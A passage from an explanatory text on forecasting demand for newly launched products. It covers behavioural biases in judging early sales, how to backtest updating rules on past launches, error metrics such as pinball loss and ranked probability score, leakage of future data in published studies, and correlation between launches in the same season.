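Kremer and colleagues found that people reacted too much when the level was constant and too little when it changed a lot, and that the loss in accuracy was larger in stable conditions. Their participants were students forecasting artificial series, so experienced planners may react differently. For the invented product, a gain of 0.39 would be only slightly too high in week one, when the best gain is 0.31, but the best gain falls to 0.10 by week eight. Someone who kept using 0.39 would never estimate the level much more accurately than a Bayesian forecaster can after two weeks.

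*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports a similar pattern in how people judge evidence. Participants inferred too much from signals that were right less than about 64% of the time, and too little from more reliable ones. They also paid for too many weak signals and too few strong ones. If the invented product sold between about 61 and 139 units in its first week, a forecaster would have less than a 64% chance of correctly judging whether its true level was above or below 100. About four in ten such launches would fall in that range, where people may be especially likely to overreact.

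Choosing products by their early sales makes the problem worse. In *From Noise to Bias*, Feiler and Tong (2022) report five experiments in which people chose a new product and forecast its demand. People tended to use their own noisy reading of the information as the forecast. These forecasts were right on average for products considered separately, but too high for the products people chose to launch, because people were more likely to choose products they had overestimated. More complicated information increased this overestimation, while a second, independent forecast of the chosen product reduced it.

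The same bias can affect reorders. Suppose a retailer launches 100 products like the invented one and reorders the ten that sell the most in the first two weeks. Those ten would have averaged about 202 units a week, but their true levels would average 148. Orders based on recorded sales would be more than a third too high, while a data weight of 0.47 would give the right average. According to *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, a Tuck School of Business article on related experiments, this overestimation is more likely when there are many options, their true values are close together, or their values are very uncertain.

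Planners can also add noise to a good calculated forecast. *Human judgment*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, says that people tend to add ups and downs to a series of forecasts to make it look like past sales, even when the best forecast is the same number every week. It also describes a study of more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average, but the small, frequent ones tended to reduce it. Large adjustments helped, probably because they usually reflected promotions and other events missing from the statistical model. A planner who knows of no such event should therefore leave the calculated forecast alone.

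## Measuring accuracy in the first weeks

A forecaster can check how well a method uses early sales by testing it on past launches. For each launch, the forecaster applies the method using only the data available by a chosen week, then compares the forecast with what the product went on to sell.

### The replay test

For products that sell for at least twelve weeks, the test could run as follows.

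1. Sort past launches by date and choose a cutoff. Use only launches before the cutoff to choose attributes, variances and other settings.
2. For each later launch, build the starting forecast from the records the firm had on the launch date.
3. Forecast sales in weeks 9 to 12 at ages of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 weeks, using only the sales recorded by then.
4. Compare all five forecasts with actual sales in weeks 9 to 12.
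5. Average the errors for each product first, then across products, and report each age separately.

The data used to test a forecasting method should come from different launches than the data used to choose it, not just from later weeks. Guo and colleagues split their data by forecast date, in February 2014, so a Dell computer on sale at that time could contribute forecasts to both halves. They point out that forecasts in the second half could also draw on more data from the product itself, which makes that half an easier test than a set of new launches. Mendoza (2026), a textbook chapter on forecasting, recommends testing on data that is set aside in advance and resembles the decision. For a new product, that means launches nobody looked at while choosing the method.

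Step 2 applies to corrections as well as dates. If customers later returned a fifth of the first week's sales, the replay should use the sales figure and the estimate of future returns that the firm had at the time.

Scoring every forecast on the same weeks, regardless of the product's age when the forecast was made, keeps the task constant. If each forecast instead covered the four weeks after it was made, the launch forecast would cover the erratic opening weeks and the week-eight forecast would cover calmer ones. Errors would then fall as the product aged, even if the forecaster had learned nothing from the early sales.

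The set of products must also stay the same at every age. A garment that the shop withdraws in week six has no ordinary sales in weeks 9 to 12. Dropping it from only the week-eight results would make the method seem to improve between weeks four and eight. The tester can report withdrawn products separately at every age, scored on the weeks they were on sale.

Only the average error over many launches can show whether the updating rule is good, because a single launch shows very little. For example, the invented product's forecast is 100 units a week at launch, 125 after one week of sales and 128 after two. If sales then average 120 units a week in weeks 9 to 12, the errors are 20, 5 and 8, so the second week of sales made the forecast slightly worse.

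### What pooled results hide

In their main results, Guo and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues average errors over each product's whole life. For a processor that sells for 86 weeks, only 9% of the weekly forecasts fall in the first eight weeks. Suppose one method has an average error of 80 units in those weeks and 38 afterwards, while another has average errors of 50 and 42. Over all 86 weeks, the averages are 41.9 and 42.7, so the first method looks slightly better even though its early errors are 60% larger.

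Pooling errors also gives more weight to products that sell for longer. Life cycles in the Dell data ran from 13 to 118 weeks, so a test that forecasts every week can count the longest-lived computer about nine times as often as the shortest-lived. A buyer deciding on reorders in week two cares about both equally. Averaging the errors within each product first, and then across products, removes this imbalance.

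### Three baselines

Every replay should include three simple forecasts: the prior alone, the product's own average sales alone, and a blend of the two using the data weight. The table shows each forecast's expected root mean squared error in estimating the true weekly level in the running example.

| Weeks of sales | Prior only | Product's own sales only | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | no forecast | 40 |
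| 1 | 40 | 60 | 33 |
| 2 | 40 | 42 | 29 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| 8 | 40 | 21 | 19 |

Each baseline reveals a different fault. A method that is less accurate than the prior in week one or two is probably following noise, and one that is less accurate in week eight than a forecast based only on the product's own sales is reacting too slowly. The blend of the two is the hardest baseline to beat, and a complicated method that only matches it isn't worth the extra work.

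A replay has to compare forecasts with actual sales, and the weekly noise in those sales hides much of the benefit of updating. Scoring forecasts against average sales over several weeks reduces that noise. After two weeks of sales, the blend's error is 16% lower than the prior's when forecasting average sales over four future weeks, but only 7% lower when forecasting a single week.

For a product whose sales rise and fall, the prior-only baseline is the starting forecast. The second baseline multiplies the rest of that forecast by the ratio of actual to expected sales so far. The blend uses a multiplier between 1 and that ratio.

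### Percentage and scaled errors

Ordinary percentage errors divide each error by actual sales, so they explode for slow sellers and don't exist for a week without sales. If one product sells 200 units against a forecast of 160 and another sells 4 against a forecast of 8, the percentage errors are 20% and 100%, with an average of 60%. Weighted absolute percentage error avoids this by adding up before dividing:

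weighted error = sum of absolute errors / sum of actual sales

The combined error here is 44/204, or 22%. This figure describes the firm's total stock well but barely reflects the error for the slow seller. A firm with a few hits and many modest products should therefore also report the average error per product.

The symmetric percentage error that Guo and colleagues use favours methods that forecast too high, because it divides the difference between forecast and actual sales by their average. If a product sells 100 units, a forecast of 50 has an error of 67%, while a forecast of 150 has an error of only 40%.

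A scaled error is the forecast error divided by the typical change in the product's own past sales. Goldsmith and Sachs use a version that divides the mean squared forecast error by the mean squared month-to-month change in sales, then takes the square root of the result. They had at least 48 months of history for each car part, so they could average at least 47 changes.

After two weeks, there is only one week-to-week change in sales to divide the forecast error by. For the invented product, that change is 40 units, so a forecast that misses by 30 units every week has a scaled error of 0.75. If the product had sold 161 and then 159 units, the change would be 2 units and the same forecast error would give a scaled error of 15. If sales were equal in both weeks, the calculation would require dividing by zero, and at ages 0 and 1 there is no change to divide by. With weekly noise of 60 units,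 the single change is below 11 units in one launch in ten and above 140 in another tenth of launches. A few launches with tiny changes can therefore decide the comparison, and adding more launches doesn't fix this, because the average of such ratios doesn't converge to a finite value.

Choosing the denominator before launch solves this problem. In the example, the root mean squared week-to-week change in sales of the comparable products is 85 units. Dividing by 85 gives an error of 0.35 in either case.

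### Pinball loss and the cost of a wrong order

All of these measures count a surplus and a shortage equally, so none of them shows whether a forecast is good enough to order from. Skenderi and colleagues report that a 5% improvement in weighted error saved a fashion company more than $156,942 on its first orders. Another company could save much more or less from the same improvement, depending on which of its errors shrank.

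Pinball loss scores a forecast of one percentile. If u is the percentile written as a fraction, then

loss = u × (sales − forecast) when sales are above the forecast

loss = (1 − u) × (forecast − sales) when sales are below it

The invented product's 80th percentile for week three is 184 units. If sales are 224, the loss is 0.8 × 40, or 32, and if sales are 144, it is 0.2 × 40, or 8. The 80th percentile has the lowest expected loss of any forecast because the loss is four times as large when sales exceed the forecast as when they fall short by the same amount.

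Guo and colleagues derive the connection with ordering costs. Suppose a firm sells a product at price p, pays c for each unit, clears leftovers at s, and suffers a further loss l, such as lost goodwill, when it turns a customer away. Compared with ordering exactly the right amount, each missing unit costs p + l − c and each surplus unit costs c − s. The two costs add up to p + l − s. Dividing each by that sum gives u and 1 − u, with

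u = (p + l − c) / (p + l − s)

so that

lost profit = (p + l − s) × pinball loss

For example, with a price of $60, a unit cost of $20, a clearance price of $10 and no goodwill loss, each missing unit costs the firm $40 and each surplus unit costs $10, so u is 0.8. If the firm orders 184 units and customers want 224, it loses 40 × $40, or $1,600, which is $50 times the pinball loss of 32. If customers want 144, it loses 40 × $10, or $400, which is $50 times the pinball loss of 8.

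The score should apply to the quantity the order has to cover. In the earlier example of a ten-week order, one forecaster ordered 1,575 units and an overconfident one ordered 1,442. Because both had the same central forecast, their absolute errors would be identical in every replay. Their expected pinball losses are 97 and 105, so overconfidence raises the expected cost by about 8%, from roughly $4,860 to $5,250 at these prices.

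Measuring forecast accuracy requires knowing actual demand. If the product sold out during the weeks being scored, recorded sales are lower than demand, so methods that would have ordered too little score better than they should.

### Scoring the whole distribution

When different decisions depend on different percentiles, the forecaster needs one score for the entire distribution. The continuous ranked probability score is twice the pinball loss averaged over all percentiles. For methods that produce sampled sales figures, there is an easier calculation:

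score = average distance from the samples to actual sales − half the average distance between two samples

Suppose a forecast consists of the samples 100, 130 and 160, and the product sells 150 units. The samples are 50, 20 and 10 units away from actual sales, an average of 26.7. Two samples picked at random, with repeats allowed, also differ by an average of 26.7. The score is the first average minus half the second, which is 13.3 units. If the forecast has no spread, the second average is zero and the score equals the absolute error.

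The score penalises ranges that are too narrow. For week three of the invented product, the correct distribution has a standard deviation of 67 and an expected score of 38. A forecast with the same centre but a standard deviation of 20 has an expected score of 44, about 18% worse, even though the average absolute error is 53 for both.

The formula that Zhou and colleagues print averages the pinball loss without doubling it, but their reported scores almost certainly include the doubling. Under the printed formula, a forecast with no spread would score half its absolute error. All their reported scores for Intel are at least 70% of the corresponding average errors, so without the doubling, every method's range would be worse than no range at all. A firm that codes the formula as printed would get scores half as large as they should be and believe its forecasts were twice as good as they are.

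Interval coverage, the share of actual figures that fall inside a stated range, is easier to explain to a manager. An 80% range should contain about 80% of the actual figures. Coverage over short horizons can make an overconfident forecast look only slightly wrong. If a forecaster treats the estimate of 128 as certain, their 80% range would contain 75% of sales figures for week three but only 52% of ten-week totals. Guo's earlier Dell forecasts showed the same pattern, with much worse coverage for cumulative sales than for weekly sales.

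Measuring coverage also takes many launches. Over 40 independent launches, a well-calibrated 80% range could easily contain anywhere from 68% to 92% of the actual sales figures. Ten weekly forecasts for each launch aren't 400 independent checks, because if the level is wrong in one week it is usually wrong in the next. Pooling results across product ages can hide poor early coverage too. For an 86-week product, coverage of 60% in the first eight weeks and 82% afterwards averages 80%.

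A range can have the right coverage and still be too wide to be useful. For the ten-week total, the prior-only range of 1,000 ± 567 units and the blend's range of 1,282 ± 445 should both contain the actual total in 80% of launches, but two weeks of sales make the blend's range 22% narrower. Coverage should therefore always be reported with the width of the range.

### Information from the future

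All these measures are misleading if the replay uses information that arrived after the forecast date. This leakage is easy to miss when it happens during data preparation.

The Dell study by Hu and colleagues got its best results by grouping products by the shape of their sales curves. Guo and colleagues declined to use that grouping as a benchmark, objecting that it uses the values of the upcoming series, which "would not be available at the time of prediction". For example, a forecaster can't put a new computer in the early-peak group based on its own sales until those sales have peaked.

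Grouping products by their later sales can reduce the measured error even when the grouping has no predictive value. Suppose later sales differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 60 units. A tester splits the products into those with above-average and below-average later sales, then uses each group's average as the forecast for every product in it. The root-mean-square error falls from 60 to 36 units, although nobody could have made those forecasts at launch.

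In the appendix by Hu and colleagues, grouping 86 products by their known features reduced the scaled error by 1.7% compared with no grouping. Grouping by category reduced it by 2.2%, and grouping by the shape of the sales curve by 4.8%. Features and category are known before launch, but the shape isn't. Some of the extra gain from shape may be genuine, since products in the same category can have quite different curves, but we can't tell from this study how much. A clean test would form the shape groups from earlier products, then assign each new product to a group using only its attributes and the sales seen so far.

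In the second case, the CDLF study scaled each Intel processor's sales by its highest weekly figure. If that maximum came from the whole life cycle, as the description suggests, every scaled early figure contained information about the peak. This matters for products like the invented A and B, whose first four weeks of sales are almost identical in units.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
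| Product A, units | 120 | 144 | 170 | 195 |
| Product B, units | 120 | 143 | 169 | 199 |
| Product A, share of its peak | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Product B, share of its peak | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

After scaling, the products are easy to tell apart in week one. A's figure of 0.77 in week four means that its weekly sales can rise by at most another 30%, while B's figure of 0.30 means that its weekly sales will more than triple. Early sales in units don't show how much growth remains. Converting the scaled forecasts back into units requires the peak again.

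It is unclear how much this affected CDLF's lead over the other methods, because that depends on whether they received the same scaled figures. The tester can easily prevent the leak by dividing by a number fixed before launch, such as the average peak of the comparable products.

Comparable products that are still selling cause a third kind of leakage. Zhou and colleagues chose reference products from those launched earlier and defined the reference library as complete life cycles. But a product launched ten weeks before the new one has only ten weeks of sales when the new one launches. The rest of its sales curve hasn't happened yet, and it may include the same Christmas peak or market slump that the new product will go through.

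Product life cycles in the Intel data must overlap heavily. The records span 187 weeks, and half of the processors sold for 109 weeks or more. Two life cycles that long can't fit one after the other in 187 weeks, so any two processors in the longer-lived half were on sale together for some time. A replay can still use these products, but it has to cut off each one's record at the forecast origin and move the cutoff forward as the new product ages. Waiting for complete histories, as Guo and colleagues did, also prevents later sales from leaking into the forecast, but it favours short-lived products.

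### Accuracy by length of history

Published tests that vary the length of the sales history mostly concern first purchases. *An Empirical Comparison of New Product Trial Forecasting Models* (Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski, 1998) compared eight models and three ways of fitting them on 19 consumer packaged goods. Simple models with little flexibility forecast significantly better than complex ones, and models with S-shaped curves did worse. Models that allowed for some customers buying sooner than others also tended to do better.

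Wright and Stern reproduce the error figures for three of the simpler models. With 13 weeks of data, the forecasts of how many people would have bought by the end of the year were off by 23% to 24% on average. With 26 weeks, the errors were 12% for two of the models and 18% for the third. The Bass model was among the four more complex models that had done worse.

Wright and Stern then applied their own method to the same 19 test-market products and to 12 national launches. The method scales up the number of buyers so far using the average pattern of earlier launches. They report errors for year-end forecasts made at many more product ages. But the year-end total includes people who had already bought when the forecast was made, and their number was known. Dividing each error by the share of year-end buyers still to come gives an approximate error for the buyers who had to be predicted.

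| Weeks observed | Test markets: year-end error | Test markets: error in later buyers | National launches: year-end error | National launches: error in later buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 49% | 84% | 88% |
| 8 | 24% | 45% | 57% | 67% |
| 12 | 22% | 52% | 26% | 35% |
| 16 | 22% | 61% | 18% | 28% |
| 20 | 18% | 60% | 11% | 20% |
| 26 | 11% | 50% | 6% | 16% |

In the test markets, the year-end error fell by two thirds between weeks 4 and 26, but the error in forecasting later buyers hardly changed. The forecasts seemed to improve mainly because less of the year was left to predict. In the national launches, the forecasts themselves became more accurate. Early on, the number of buyers depended on how quickly shops stocked the product, and Wright and Stern note that practitioners wait a few months for distribution to settle before they interpret the figures.

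The 13% error at week 13, which Wright and Stern emphasise, looks too low given that the error was 26% a week earlier and 18% three weeks later. Five of the twelve launches had only four-weekly data, and the researchers filled in week 13 by interpolation, which would normally use the week-16 figure and so let later sales into the forecast. With so few launches, chance may explain more of the dip than this leakage does. Either way, a manager should expect an error nearer 20% or 25% after one quarter, in line with the results for the 34 later drug launches.

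Those drug launches also show the value of a crude baseline. Extending the first 13 weeks' growth in a straight line gave a year-end error of 41%, compared with 28% for the best conventional model and 26% for Wright and Stern's method. Their abstract reports a 43% reduction in error, but that is for week-by-week forecasts over the rest of the year, and the reduction in year-end error was 8%.

*Forecasting new product trial in a controlled test market environment* (Hardie, Fader and Zeithammer, 2003) points out that most models of this type also ignored the effects of marketing. With such a model, the effect on sales of a promotion planned for week 14 would count as forecast error, even though the firm knew about the promotion in week 13.

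More recent studies have varied the length of the history in less comparable ways. Goldsmith and Sachs forecast the remaining demand for car parts after 48, 60 and 72 months. The scaled error of their pooled method fell from 0.94 to 0.79 and then 0.74, while the error of the version fitted to one part at a time fell from 1.24 to 0.99 and then 0.82. Pooling therefore helped most when the history was shortest. But the period being forecast also shrank, from 60 months to 36, so the errors fell both because the forecasts used better information and because the task became easier.

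The fashion results collected by Skenderi and colleagues can't show how much two weeks of sales improve a forecast, because the pre-launch errors are for all shops combined and the later errors are for individual shops. Wright and Stern's study is the closest of these studies to the replay test, but it starts at week four.

### Launches that share a season

A firm that has run the replay needs to know whether one method's lead could be due to chance. The simplest way is to calculate the difference between the two methods' squared errors for each launch, then compare the average difference with its standard error. In the running example, suppose the firm compares the prior with the blend after two weeks, scoring their forecasts of average sales over four later weeks. The blend's squared error is lower by about 750 on average, but the difference varies between launches with a standard deviation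 of about 2,530. The firm would need about 45 independent launches for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. With nine launches, the standard error would be larger than the expected difference.

Launches in the same season aren't independent. If coats are in fashion, nearly every coat outsells its starting forecast, and any method that trusts early sales will look good on all of them at once. The following season could reverse the result. With n launches in total, k in each season, and a correlation r between the differences for two launches in the same season, the standard error is

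(standard deviation / √n) × √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table uses a correlation of 0.2.

| Launches | Seasons | Standard error if launches were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 400 | 880 |
| 40 | 8 | 400 | 540 |
| 100 | 2 | 250 | 830 |

Forty launches in two seasons give about as much information about a forecast's accuracy as eight independent launches. Adding 60 more in the same two seasons barely helps, while spreading the original 40 over eight seasons helps far more. The problem is common because firms tend to launch products in batches. Dell, for example, launched about a quarter of its computers in February.

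To allow for this, the forecaster can average the differences within each season and treat each average as a single observation. All launches from one season should stay on the same side of the cutoff between tuning and testing. Otherwise, the method's settings will reflect the fashion or weather of the season used to test it. With only two or three seasons, even a standard error calculated this way is unreliable. The firm should then show each season's result separately and keep the simple blend unless the more complicated method is more accurate in every season.
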